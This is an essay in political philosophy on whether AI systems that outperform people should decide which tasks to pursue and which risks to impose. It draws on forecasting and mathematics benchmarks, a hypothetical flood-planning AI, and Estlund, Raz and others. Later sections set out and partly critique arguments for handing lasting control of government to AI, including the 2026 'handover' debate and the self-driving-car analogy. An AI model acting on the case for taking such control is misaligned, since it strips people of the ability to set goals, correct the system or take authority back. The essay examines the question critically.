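# Who decides which tasks to pursue and which risks to impose when machines outperform humans

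## What it means to outperform people, and what is left to decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do many tasks better than people do, and some of the companies that build them expect this to become true of nearly every task. Only a few companies, the frontier AI developers, build the most capable systems. Their success bears on the old question of how much say in government should belong to whoever knows most. Societies have long argued over how far to let physicians, engineers and economists decide for everyone else, and one common objection is that experts are often wrong. That objection would not apply to a machine that was hardly ever wrong. The case against letting such a machine decide would then depend on the other objections, about rights, fairness and agreement, and it is worth knowing whether those are enough.

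### Better at what, and by whose measure

Superior performance means doing a specified task better than people do, by a stated measure of success. A claim that a machine outperforms people is meaningless without a task and can't be tested without a measure. Somebody has to choose both, and these choices can change the result a good deal.

Forecasting is a good place to see this. Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events, runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, according to the news agency AFP. No AI had won the contest before, as Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The change came fast. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalled writing only a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with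 the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought them close. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, though he had the contest's leaderboard to point to.)

Metaculus also matched a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots that summer, and the people finished slightly ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put their lead at 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The teams were effectively tied, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten if they were equally good. But people held the top four places in the individual rankings, and when Wilson pooled all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the bots fell about 12 points behind. One season of Metaculus results can therefore show AI forecasting better than people, worse, or about as well,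 depending on the contest and on how the organisers combine the entries.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record) a score of 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. As Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, a forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 100, and one who gave every event a 50 percent chance would score 50. A forecaster could earn 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9 percent to every event that happened and 31.1 percent to every event that didn't. The best AI systems have therefore matched the superforecasters, but both are far from predicting the future perfectly. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, with the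 scores statistically adjusted for difficulty.

How well AI forecasts also depends on the kind of question. Contest questions are mostly about whether something will happen, but a government usually wants to know what will happen *if* it does something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but still ranked the machines behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Trading requires a different skill from being right on average, because traders profit by finding where other bettors are wrong. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes meeting a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets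 on events.

Even in mathematics, where a proof is either correct or it isn't, people have to decide what counts as good work. In October 2026 First Proof, a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to five systems, and its referees scored each answer separately for correctness, exposition and crediting earlier work. The best system solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven, but the referees found adequate citations in only four of its ten answers (First Proof, 2026). Whether Astra's score should be seven or four depends on whether a proof that fails to credit its sources is good work, which mathematicians have to decide among themselves. Mathematicians also chose the task. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), they submitted unpublished problems that they had already solved in at most 12 pages, and the organisers selected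 ten. Since a person had already solved every problem, the test could show machines equalling mathematicians on correctness but not surpassing them.

A larger result from the same month does show that. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 unsolved problems, and it produced results on 372 of them, a little over 9 percent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wondered whether the release made for the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. The success rate depends on which problems were chosen and what counts as a solution. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases, so counting only full solutions leaves roughly 234 problems, or 6 percent of the list. Leech and colleagues also mention that 90 of the results belong to the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but that ranking reflects the opinion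 of AI systems, so in a small way machines are already judging which problems are important as well as solving them.

The achievements are still substantial, and a case for human control that depends on today's gaps in machine skill will probably fail. Alexander notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. It is safer to assume that the gaps will close and to ask what would then be left for people to decide.

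### Expertise, power, authority and legitimacy

When a patient refuses an operation that a surgeon recommends, the surgeon is not allowed to perform it, even though she knows far better than the patient how to operate and quite possibly knows better whether to.

This case separates three things that everyday speech confuses. The surgeon has *expertise*, the knowledge and skill to decide or act well. She also has *power*, the ability to bring something about even against resistance, because her team could sedate the patient and go ahead. But she lacks *authority*, the right to make decisions that bind others. The patient has authority on this matter, so his refusal binds the surgeon even if it is foolish. Being correct, or explaining why she is correct, does not give her the right to overrule him.

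*Legitimacy* is the moral standing of a decision-maker or procedure that makes it permissible to enforce its decisions. For example, the patient may have a dangerous infection and want to leave the hospital. In many countries a public health officer can order him to stay, and guards may then stop him at the door. Even if the officer knows less about the infection than the surgeon does, any right the guards have to use force comes from the law behind the order and from how that law was made. If the law were a sham, the guards would still have the power to stop him, but they would have no legitimacy.

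In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) argues that a doctor's right to perform procedures on us comes mainly from our consent, and only secondarily from what the doctor knows. But most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so political authority needs some other basis. Estlund thinks expertise cannot be that basis, and calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". He also distinguishes the moral reasons a political procedure might give people to obey its decisions, which belong to authority as defined above, from the moral permission it might give to enforce them, which belongs to legitimacy. The two usually occur together, so people rarely use separate words for them.

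AI systems can gain expertise through training, and power when somebody connects them to a bank account, a weapon or a set of floodgates. Neither event, on its face, grants authority, so anyone who thinks a machine has the right to decide should explain where that right came from.

### A city and its flood planner

Suppose a city on a tidal river owns an AI system that forecasts floods and plans defences against them better than any engineer. Its forecasts are accurate, its designs are sound, and nobody has tampered with the software.

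The city has two districts at risk. Harbourside has 5,000 residents and expensive buildings, and a flood there would do $2 billion of damage. Lowfield has 20,000 residents in cheaper housing, where a flood would do $200 million of damage. The system works out two plans that cost the same. A high wall around Harbourside would cut the yearly chance of a flood there to 1 in 1,000 and leave Lowfield with a chance of 1 in 50. A lower wall along the whole bank would give both districts a chance of 1 in 200. Multiplying each chance by the damage, or by the number of residents, gives the yearly averages:

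| Measure | High wall at Harbourside | Lower wall along the whole bank |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly damage | $6 million | $11 million |
| Average number of residents flooded per year | 405 | 125 |
| Highest yearly chance of a flood in either district | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |

The high wall is better if the aim is to save property, and worse by either of the other measures. Better forecasting would not settle the choice, because both columns already assume perfect forecasts. In engineering terms, the system needs an objective function, a formula that scores each outcome so that the computer can search for the highest score. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) observes that there is no established science for choosing a society's objective function, and reports doubts about whether a single score suits social systems at all. People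 could ask the AI to choose the formula too, but it would then be choosing between Harbourside's buildings and Lowfield's residents, and its skill in hydrology does not obviously qualify it to make that choice.

The system's skill also leaves open whether to build a wall at all, as well as which one. The money could instead build housing for families in the city who need homes this winter whether or not the river rises. *Task selection* is the question of which goals should come first, how much of the budget each should get, and who decides. It comes up before the planner has drawn anything.

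Whatever the city builds, some danger will remain, which engineers call residual risk. If it builds the high wall, most of that risk falls on Lowfield, where people will face a chance of flooding that a different decision would have spared them. *Risk imposition* is acting in a way that exposes others to a chance of harm they would not otherwise face. When may a city impose risk on some of its residents for the sake of the rest, and does it owe them anything in return?

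The wall will also make the land behind it safe to build on, which will raise its price. The owners in Harbourside will then gain from a project that every taxpayer funded, while a tenant next door may gain nothing and pay a higher rent. This leaves open who should receive the benefits and who gets to divide them.

*Consent* is agreement that is informed, voluntary and could have been refused. The surgeon can get it from one patient at a time, but a wall protects or fails to protect a whole district, so one household in Lowfield cannot decline the plan while its neighbours accept. What kind of say, if any, would make the decision acceptable to the people who have to live with it?

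### Adviser, delegation, handover

These four questions, about tasks, risks, benefits and consent, have different stakes depending on what the city lets its planner do.

The system might be an *adviser*. It presents the two walls and the table, the city council votes, and human engineers build its choice. The council keeps all the authority but may have less influence than it thinks, because the system chose which two plans to present out of the thousands it considered, and a council with no engineers of its own cannot easily tell what it missed. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between an AI system and the people or institutions that oversee it. As the gap widens, a vote can become a formality without anyone changing the rules.

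Under *delegation*, the council gives the system a limited power to make decisions, which the council can supervise and revoke. Storms are a natural case for this because a tide can rise before the council has time to meet. The council might allow the system to open and close the floodgates by itself, provided that it never diverts water into Lowfield, records every gate movement for inspection, and lets an engineer on duty override it. The permission might lapse each year unless the council renews it. The system now makes decisions that affect people's safety, but the council still sets the goal and the limits.

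A *handover* gives AI systems lasting control over the direction of a society, whether or not people can take it back. In the city, the planner would indefinitely set the budget, weigh housing against flood walls, and choose which district bears the risk. A right of recall would not turn this back into delegation, because the control is neither limited in scope nor meant to end. A council that can cancel the arrangement but no longer sets any goals is not governing while the arrangement lasts. Whether a society should ever choose a handover became openly disputed in 2026.

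A city could also get there without ever deciding to. The council delegates the gates, then the maintenance budget, because the gates depend on it, then building permits, because new houses change the drainage. Each step is sensible given the one before. After twenty years, the system may still be an adviser under its contract. The real arrangement is clearer from what would happen if the council withdrew its permission, and from whether any city employee would still know how to work the gates.

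## Does knowing better give a right to decide?

The flood planner knows more about the river than anyone else in the city, and many people have thought that knowing more should put someone in charge. *Epistocracy* is rule by those who know more, or a system that gives them more political power. The argument for it is short and very old, and it doesn't require the experts to be human.

### The argument in three premises

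In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund, who named the expert/boss fallacy, sets out the argument as three claims before rejecting it. They run roughly as follows:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others, whatever procedure people use to choose between them.
2. A relatively small number of people know better than the rest which answers those are.
3. Their knowledge is a good enough reason for them to have authority over everyone else.

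Anyone who accepts all three has to accept that the people who know best should rule. Plato accepted this conclusion, and in the *Republic* he wanted philosophers to be kings because he thought democracy puts popular people in power instead of wise ones. His teacher, Socrates, agreed that wisdom would give someone a claim to rule, but denied that anybody was wise enough. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill proposed a much milder version, in which less educated people would keep their votes and better educated people would have extra ones. He expected this to make everyone better off, including the people with fewer votes. When two people disagree, Mill wrote, the wiser has a claim to more weight, but "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is".

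Some defenders of democracy reject the first premise. They hold that politics is only a matter of what people happen to want, so no political answer is better than another. Estlund thinks this view has unacceptable implications. It would mean that people who campaigned for civil rights laws were confused about what they were doing, because they believed that segregation was unjust and would have stayed unjust even if they had lost every vote.

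The second premise is quite modest. It doesn't require the wiser people to be infallible, and it doesn't specify who they are. People may resist it because it sounds insulting, but it is compatible with the moral equality of all people. Upbringing and education affect how well people judge political questions, and people with poor judgment still deserve equal respect.

A machine that outperforms everyone would make the second premise even harder to deny, at least in the subjects where it excels. The argument also assumes that experts will act on what they know, which Estlund grants by supposing that they are about as well-meaning as the average citizen. This assumption holds for the flood planner because it has no hidden aims, but nobody should take it for granted with a real system. The remaining dispute is over the third premise.

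### Why being right does not make you the boss

Estlund objects that a step is missing between "she would rule better" and "she may rule". Someone could try to fill the gap with a general principle, such as that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. In a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he applies this principle to religion. The rest of us could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was true. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was true, and they already believe it is. Few people would accept that, and Estlund points out that the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics.

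In the example, an atheist under Catholic law would have to obey for reasons he can sensibly doubt, which seems objectionable even if the reasons are true. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, Estlund proposes an *acceptability requirement*, under which nobody may legitimately coerce another person without a justification that is acceptable from every qualified point of view. A point of view is qualified unless it is crazy, vicious or disqualified in some similar way. Estlund doesn't complete the list of disqualifying faults, but he insists that many qualified points of view are mistaken.

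Critics have attacked the requirement from both sides. Some ask why it should exclude anyone's objections. But if every objection counted, a man who believed that women were inferior could make women's suffrage illegitimate by objecting to it. Estlund admits that this doesn't quite settle the question, because in some matters, such as sex, a refusal is decisive however bad the reasons behind it. Still, almost every law has some opponent, so counting every objection would make almost every law illegitimate.

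Others ask why a mistaken objection should count at all, since someone who cares about truth should care only about correct objections. Estlund replies that there is also a truth about which objections can defeat a justification. Some mistaken objections may be able to, and someone who cares about truth would then have to accept that.

The requirement excludes rule by experts in a few steps. Take Mill's extra votes for the educated:

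1. The state may enforce its laws only if it can justify its power to every qualified point of view.
2. To justify the extra votes, their defender has to claim that educated people judge political questions better.
3. A sensible person can doubt this. Perhaps education improves people's economics but tends to come with wealth, or with something else that narrows their view of what poorer people need.
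4. The claim therefore cannot be part of the justification, even if it is true.
5. Nothing else supports the extra votes, so the state may not impose laws made with them.

The argument depends mostly on step three, which Estlund calls the demographic objection. His opponent on Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan, had compared economists with the public and controlled for race, class, gender and religion. Estlund answered that people know to control for these factors only because of past mistakes, and that there may be other factors nobody has noticed yet. For his objection, it is enough that a reasonable citizen could suspect the educated of bias, and he doesn't claim that they are biased. He conjectures that no ranking of citizens by political wisdom would survive such suspicions.

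Democracy has to satisfy the requirement too, and Estlund doesn't think its fairness is enough, because flipping a coin is also fair and far cheaper than an election. He thinks people prefer voting because they expect discussion and voting to get better answers than chance would, and because all qualified points of view can agree on that. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't release a prisoner he privately believes to be innocent, because the trial was a reasonably good way of judging the prisoner's guilt, even though juries make mistakes. Estlund allows that some other method might find better answers than democracy, so a machine that did would not refute him.

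### Majorities give orders too

Caplan argued on Cato Unbound that voters hold irrational beliefs because a false political belief does almost no harm to the person who holds it. In *The Bossy Majority*, a later post there, he pointed out that a majority also gives people orders. If most voters want a tariff, they force every consumer to pay more, so a panel of economists that blocks the tariff is protecting consumers from interference. Caplan also suggested that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it is more arrogant to do so when you don't.

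Estlund conceded in *On Bosses*, his reply in the same debate, that a majority gives orders just as a panel would. He had meant only that "because I know best" is not a satisfactory reason for someone to be boss, not that nobody could be a legitimate one. Caplan thought it a much more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us", and asked how wrong a majority could be before Estlund would call it too unreasonable to rule. He also suspected that the argument was circular, because if a view's popularity makes it reasonable, the majority will always count as reasonable.

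The book gives a better answer than the debate did. Someone who loses a vote is subject to the majority only on that decision, and may be in the majority on the next. If votes are unequal, some people are formally and permanently under the rule of others. This is an additional kind of power, and it ought not to exist without an additional justification. That explains why unequal votes are harder to justify than equal ones, without relying on the majority being right or even popular. But it doesn't answer Caplan's question about how bad a majority can get.

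Jason Brennan, a political philosopher who defends epistocracy, avoids the fallacy in an argument that Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan agrees that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to power, just as a nutritionist may not force you onto a diet she knows would be good for you. But he argues that voting is power over other people, and that if some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that is a reason not to give them this power. So he needs to show only that some voters are bad enough to exclude, without claiming that anybody is good enough to rule.

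Democrats cannot dismiss this clever reversal by saying that competence is irrelevant to voting. In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), Estlund notes that nearly everyone already accepts a competence threshold, because they agree that young children shouldn't vote. Democrats need to explain why the threshold should be there and no higher. But somebody would still have to decide which adults fall below a higher threshold, and sensible people would dispute the test as much as they would dispute a list of experts. In *Against Epistocracy*, Piero Moraro argues that Brennan confuses a voter's competence with her trustworthiness, and doubts that epistocracy would reduce the risks of bad voting.

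Brennan's argument also gives less support to rule by a machine than to rule by well-informed people. It takes power away from incompetent voters and lets the others keep theirs. If every human were incompetent compared with a machine, the argument would disqualify everyone and leave the city without a government. Giving the machine authority would then require a positive reason, which Brennan set out to avoid giving.

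The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that the acceptability requirement rules out every form of epistocracy. It may stop a city from naming a few wise rulers, but he argues that it allows Mill's plural voting. Reasonable people might agree that education generally improves political judgment even if they disagree about every particular expert. The strength of his argument depends on the demographic objection, since Estlund grants that education has this benefit and says only that something else might cancel it.

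Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the third premise because the available options can depend on who is choosing. Suppose the lower wall needs a strip of land from every riverside household, and the households would give it up after a vote but not on a planner's orders. The planner would then pick the best of a poor set of options, while less skilled voters might get a better wall by picking the second best of a good set. This seems right, but the voters' advantage would vanish if people became just as willing to cooperate with the planner.

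The most damaging reply may be that the requirement rules out democracy along with epistocracy. Thomas Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, begins by granting democracy its best mathematical argument, Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and a despot picks the right one 98 percent of the time while each voter does so only 52 percent of the time. If the voters judge independently, a majority of them is more likely to be right than the despot once there are more than 2,633 voters. By this reckoning, even a very good machine might be less accurate than a majority vote in a city of 25,000.

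But the theorem holds only if voters do not share their mistakes and are, on average, right more often than wrong. Voters who all consulted the same AI system would hardly meet the first condition. Mulligan cites Caplan's evidence that the public underestimates the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and is too gloomy about the economy. A reasonable person could think that these shared biases outweigh the wisdom of the crowd. If a reasonable suspicion of bias is enough to defeat epistocracy, it should defeat democracy too. Mulligan concludes that the test is flawed, because a sound objection to one system must not rule out every plausible system.

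Estlund anticipated this worry and again answers that equal votes avoid the extra burden that unequal votes carry. Mulligan objects that citizens already live under police officers and agency officials whom they don't directly control. Mulligan also argues that plural voting gives everyone a vote, so it may count as democratic under Estlund's own definition, and that a starting point with no unjustified power would be anarchy, not democracy.

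The point about officials seems weak, since voters can change the law under which an agency works. The point about anarchy is stronger. Estlund agrees that democracy must satisfy the requirement, so he cannot treat democracy as the default. He has to show that no qualified person could doubt that voting does better than chance, and Caplan's evidence makes that harder. Mulligan would rather change the requirement. He thinks an objection is reasonable only if some evidence supports it, whereas Estlund allows suspicions that nobody could test in practice. Democracy might satisfy Mulligan's version, but rule by a well-tested expert might satisfy it too.

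### An expert you cannot find is no help

Daniel Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise* (2016), thinks that democrats can reject epistocracy without any of this. He thinks the best reason to obey an expert is that doing so makes up for one's own unreliability, which is a variant of Joseph Raz's "service" view of authority. For example, a plane passenger with no medical training who wants to save a heart attack victim should do what a doctor on board tells her, because she will do better that way than by guessing.

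But obedience helps only if she can tell who the doctor is. Viehoff calls this the identifiability condition. Suppose a resident is right about some question 65 percent of the time when he decides for himself. Two people offer to decide for him. One is an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, and the other is a fraud who is right 30 percent of the time. If he can't tell them apart and picks at random, he will be right only 60 percent of the time. He gains from obeying only if he can pick the expert more than about 58 percent of the time.

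Political authority also has to cover nearly everyone, a requirement Viehoff calls the convergence condition. If you should obey one expert and your neighbour should obey another, neither expert can run the city.

Both conditions are easy enough to meet with shoemakers and doctors. People who can't make a shoe can tell whether it fits, and people with different ideas about medicine can agree about which doctor's patients recover. But a government that tells people what they must do, all things considered, has to answer moral questions. The only way to check whether somebody has been right about justice is to compare her past judgments with the ones you reach after careful thought. People whose considered judgments differ will therefore recognise different experts. They may agree about who is calm or unbiased, but too many people have those qualities to single out one ruler that way.

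People who follow a convention of obeying whoever holds a certain title, without asking whether the title goes with wisdom, might do well for a while. But a title that brings power attracts people who want the power and will get the title without the wisdom. Citizens who never knew why they were obeying would have no way to notice that the title no longer went with wisdom.

Viehoff's conclusion doesn't depend on equality. He remarks that even slaveholders would have to accept it if they wanted to defend their rule by claiming to know better. It does depend on people disagreeing about morality as they do now, which he thinks is unlikely to change. It also leaves experts a large role in government. If an office already has authority for some other reason, voters may try to fill it with the most reliable person they can find, because everyone will then benefit from her judgment whether or not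 they can recognise it.

### A machine whose record anyone can check

Suppose the flood planner takes the expert's place. For twenty years it has published a forecast before every high tide. Anyone can check these forecasts against the harbour gauge, and every year they have been more accurate than those of the best engineers.

This removes much of the doubt about who the expert is. Residents can read a tide gauge even if they couldn't forecast the tide, so the planner meets Viehoff's identifiability condition as easily as the shoemaker does. People in Harbourside and Lowfield read the same gauge and will settle on the same forecaster. A title such as "certified planner" might tempt a developer to get the certificate without the skill, but a public check at every tide would soon expose the lack of skill.

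The demographic objection weakens too. A machine has no social class, but the people who built it do, and they may have left Lowfield's blocked drains out of the data. The residents can check this by comparing the planner's errors in the two districts. If the errors are equally small, anyone who still suspects bias needs to give evidence. Estlund's more generous rule, which admits suspicions nobody can test, is hard to defend here, because under it no record, however long, could show that one forecaster was better than another. The record does cover only the last twenty years of tides, and the next twenty may be different.

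The city still can't tell from the record which wall to build. In an earlier essay, *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund explains why past success is a poor test of political expertise. You can judge a mechanic by whether your car runs, because everyone agrees that a car should run. But people disagree about the goals of politics, so they have no agreed result by which to judge a political expert.

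A more ambitious test would not get around the problem. Viehoff notes that you can sometimes learn to trust another person's moral judgment. If you often disagree with her at first but come to agree after long thought, you have reason to follow her when you have no time to think. A machine could build up a record like this with every resident. But a tenant in Lowfield and an owner in Harbourside may come to different views, and a machine that served each of them well would then give them different advice, though the city can build only one of the walls. If the machine brought everyone round to the same view, the residents could not tell from their agreement whether it had found the truth or had merely become very persuasive.

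The case is different if the residents set the goal themselves. Viehoff mentions a chief scientist in a country whose citizens have voted to keep the spread of disease as low as possible. People there may have a duty to follow her instructions, because doing so is the best way to achieve the goal they chose. The flood planner could have the same kind of authority once the city had chosen what to protect. That authority would come from the city's choice and would end if the city chose differently.

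Suppose, though, that everyone did agree on the standard. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a system called Landru that studies what the whole population wants and designs policies that people generally agree are far better than the politicians' own. Politicians begin to copy its proposals, and eventually the public votes to do without politicians. Slater's concern is that citizens no longer authorise what their government does. He compares this to an assistant ordering new furniture without asking her employer, who can feel wronged even if he would have ordered the same furniture himself. Slater thinks the public could still authorise an AI's decisions, perhaps by voting on them, as long as somebody can explain the decisions to voters.

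A society is not much like one employer, because when a majority authorises a policy, those who voted against it have not. Estlund makes this point against collective self-government in general. Even if a society could literally govern itself, its individual members would still live under rules that other people had made. An objection to machine rule should therefore be based on what that rule does to individuals.

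One possible answer appeals to equal standing. Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, argues that citizens should have equal power over political decisions because equal power is a public sign that everyone's interests matter equally. On this view, giving a graduate three votes and her neighbour one insults the neighbour, even if the graduate votes wisely and with the neighbour's welfare in mind, because the neighbour can see that her judgment about her own interests has less weight in law.

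The argument is clearest against human experts and harder to apply to a machine. If the planner governed everybody, no citizen would stand above any other, and owners and tenants would have equal power because none of them would have any. Estlund noticed the same thing about the coin, which gives everyone an equal chance of changing the result only because nobody has any chance. Equality alone therefore can't explain what would be wrong with rule by the planner. Residents might complain of domination, since they would be subject to a power outside their control, but that complaint is about control and would apply even if the planner treated them all identically.

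The argument from equal standing still has force for two reasons. First, a company that could retrain the planner would have a power over the residents that they did not have over the company. This is the permanent inequality Estlund objects to, with a developer in place of the graduates. Second, Christiano's argument requires that people be treated publicly as equals. A tenant in Lowfield who loses a vote can see that her vote counted as much as anyone's. Under the planner, she would have to trust that a formula gave her home and safety the same weight as everyone else's, and the two walls show how much the outcome can depend on the formula. A very good explanation from the planner might reassure her, but she would have to rely on that explanation, whereas she can check the result of a vote by counting.

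How much should equal standing matter if a machine would govern far better than people? Estlund considers a similar question about human experts in *Epistocratic Paternalism*. He supposes that each person has a right not to live under laws over which others have more power, and compares it with the right to run one's own life. That second right has limits. Parents may overrule a small child because the child decides badly and the parents would avoid serious mistakes. If a large enough gap in competence can override the right to run one's own life, perhaps it can also override the right to equal power over the laws. The case for the experts may even be stronger than the case for the parents, because a bad voter harms other people as well as herself.

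Estlund's limit allows interference only when a person falls below some threshold of competence and the interference would prevent serious error. A parent may not take over a competent adult's life merely because the parent would run it better. As machines improve, they meet the second condition more easily, but a city council that was competent last year does not fall below the threshold because a better planner has arrived. Anyone who wants the machine to rule on these grounds has to argue that people govern badly by some standard other than comparison with the machine. Some critics of democracy believe this, and Estlund says that democrats have to answer them.

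## The case for letting better machines govern

Estlund objected that experts are not entitled to rule just because they know best. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a way to connect knowledge with authority, and it applies rather well to machines.

### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that authorities exist to serve the people they give orders to, a view he called the *service conception*. Its central test is the normal justification thesis. An authority normally has a right to a person's obedience if she is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting its orders as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

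An authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it governs, whether or not they feel like acting on them. A resident of Lowfield has reason to keep her children out of flood water and to leave the road clear for her neighbours, even on a night when she can't be bothered. If she accepts an order as binding, she lets it replace her own weighing of those reasons instead of treating it as one more reason to weigh.

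People can make fewer mistakes by obeying a more accurate machine even when they disagree with it. Suppose the flood planner tells residents to leave or to stay before each of 1,000 dangerous tides, and is right 980 times. A resident judging for herself is right 800 times, and her mistakes are independent of the planner's. The two will disagree about roughly 212 tides, and the planner will be right about 196 of them. If she obeys only when she agrees, she is right 800 times, just as she would be without the planner. If she always obeys, she is right 980 times. To do better than that, she would have to pick out disagreements in which she is right more than half the time, and she is right in only about 16 of the 212.

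In a 2006 essay, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argued that better compliance justifies authority only in matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Philosophers call this the independence condition. Marriage, for example, does not meet this condition. A matchmaking program might choose better husbands than women choose for themselves, but it would still have no authority to assign them.

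Authority of this sort can cover some people and subjects but not others. Raz accepted that a government might have authority over most people about the safety of medicines but none over an expert pharmacologist, who would gain nothing by obeying. He thought someone who had lived beside a river all his life might likewise be exempt from the government's rules about that river. The flood planner forecasts better than any engineer, and presumably better than the most experienced boatman, so nobody in the city could claim this exemption about tides.

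Neither condition requires an authority to be human, or elected. Raz allowed that an authority could help people because it knows more, because it is less open to bias and temptation, because it spares them the cost of deciding, or because it can coordinate them when they would otherwise get in each other's way. A good machine might do all of these. For evacuation orders the case looks overwhelming, and it supports more than an advisory role. If Raz is right, residents would have a duty to leave when the planner told them to, even if the city had never voted on the matter. (Whether anyone may drag them out is a further question, about legitimacy.)

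A defender of machine rule can grant Raz's independence condition in full and still extend the planner's authority to the budget. Democrats might object that people should decide for themselves how to live together, but individuals don't make public decisions for themselves in a democracy either. When a resident votes for the lower wall and loses, her neighbours have decided for her, and with 25,000 residents, even the winners rarely cast the deciding vote. The machine would take over only these public decisions and leave marriages, friendships and careers alone, as any sensible government does.

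I think this is the best argument for letting machines govern, and appealing to personal choice doesn't answer it. Anyone answering it has to explain why a small share in a common decision is worth having, as Christiano tried to do by pointing to equal standing.

The argument has its own weak point, because somebody has to say which matters people should decide for themselves even if a machine would decide them better. People disagree about this, and some of them must be wrong. If the machine draws the line because its judgment is better, people keep only the decisions it leaves to them. If people draw the line, they have final authority over at least one very large question, and the machine works within limits they set. Raz's two conditions don't settle who draws it. He did add in the 2006 essay that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about who has authority over them, which brings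 back Viehoff's difficulty. Residents can check the planner's forecasts against the tide gauge, but they have no similar way to check whether it has put the line in the right place.

### Automating the state

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover*, which extends the idea of service from single orders to government as a whole. Alexander treats the state as a service provider and thinks people may automate a service. Residents want dry streets and honest courts. If a machine supplied both more reliably than officials do, it isn't obvious what residents would lose by switching.

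Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first of three posts about the controversy, distinguishes two views that Alexander thinks critics confuse. *Successionism* holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone who works on AI safety opposes it. *Handoverism* puts human interests first, but holds that people may serve them best by putting aligned AI systems, meaning systems whose aims match the ones people meant them to have, in control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

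He also distinguishes several forms that AI rule might take. Parekh illustrates his post with a slider that runs from human control through five visions, which appear to be Alexander's: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest how much each would leave to people. Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic, and for decades its army let elected governments run the country but removed several that it thought had betrayed his principles. An AI on that model would leave ordinary politics alone and step in only to protect the constitution. "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI system, suggests a machine in an executive office, and "Parliament of Angels" suggests many machines deliberating. Political philosophers use "night watchman" for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

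The last form has no such limits. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander's suggestion that people who had built a godlike AI, and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, might ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo, a scientist and writer who opposes handover, thinks Alexander favours this form, though she adds that she may be misreading him. Parekh also attributes this preference to Alexander, but without her caveat.

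These forms differ enough that someone could reasonably accept one and reject another. A President Claude that served a fixed term and could be dismissed by a legislature would be closer to delegation than to handover. A Kemalist AI would let the city hold its vote on the two walls and would intervene only if, say, the winning side tried to cancel the next election. But if nobody could ever remove it, humans would have permanently lost the power to decide a handful of constitutional questions on which everything else depends.

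The service argument supports the narrow forms much better than it supports God, a machine asked to arrange the world as it sees fit. A customer tells a caterer what the party is for and how much there is to spend. She may give a decorator a free hand with the living room, but she can still dismiss him if she hates the wallpaper. God would have no such instructions to follow, and perhaps no customer who could complain. Residents also differ from customers under any government, because a city provides walls to people who didn't ask for them and makes them pay. Alexander's defenders can fairly reply that people can't easily take their custom away from human governments either. This shows that human states are imperfect service providers, but it doesn't settle who should decide what a government provides.

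### From driving to governing

Supporters of handing decisions to AI often compare it with self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less or not at all. Mills (2026) described this comparison in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news site Axios. She attributes the general thought to "Amodei and others", meaning Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In her summary, refusing AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it can prevent disasters better than any person. She doesn't quote Amodei saying this.

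Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

1. Self-driving cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do.
2. If there are two ways to do the same thing, people should choose the one that kills fewer people, unless the other has an advantage great enough to outweigh the deaths.
3. Driving for oneself has no advantage that great.
4. So people should let the cars drive.
5. AI systems will be better at governing than people, just as they are better at driving.
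6. So people should let AI systems govern.

The argument is strong through step four. Suppose human drivers in the city kill ten people a year and self-driving cars would kill two. A resident who kept driving because she enjoyed it would expose pedestrians to a danger she could easily remove, and her enjoyment would be a poor justification for it.

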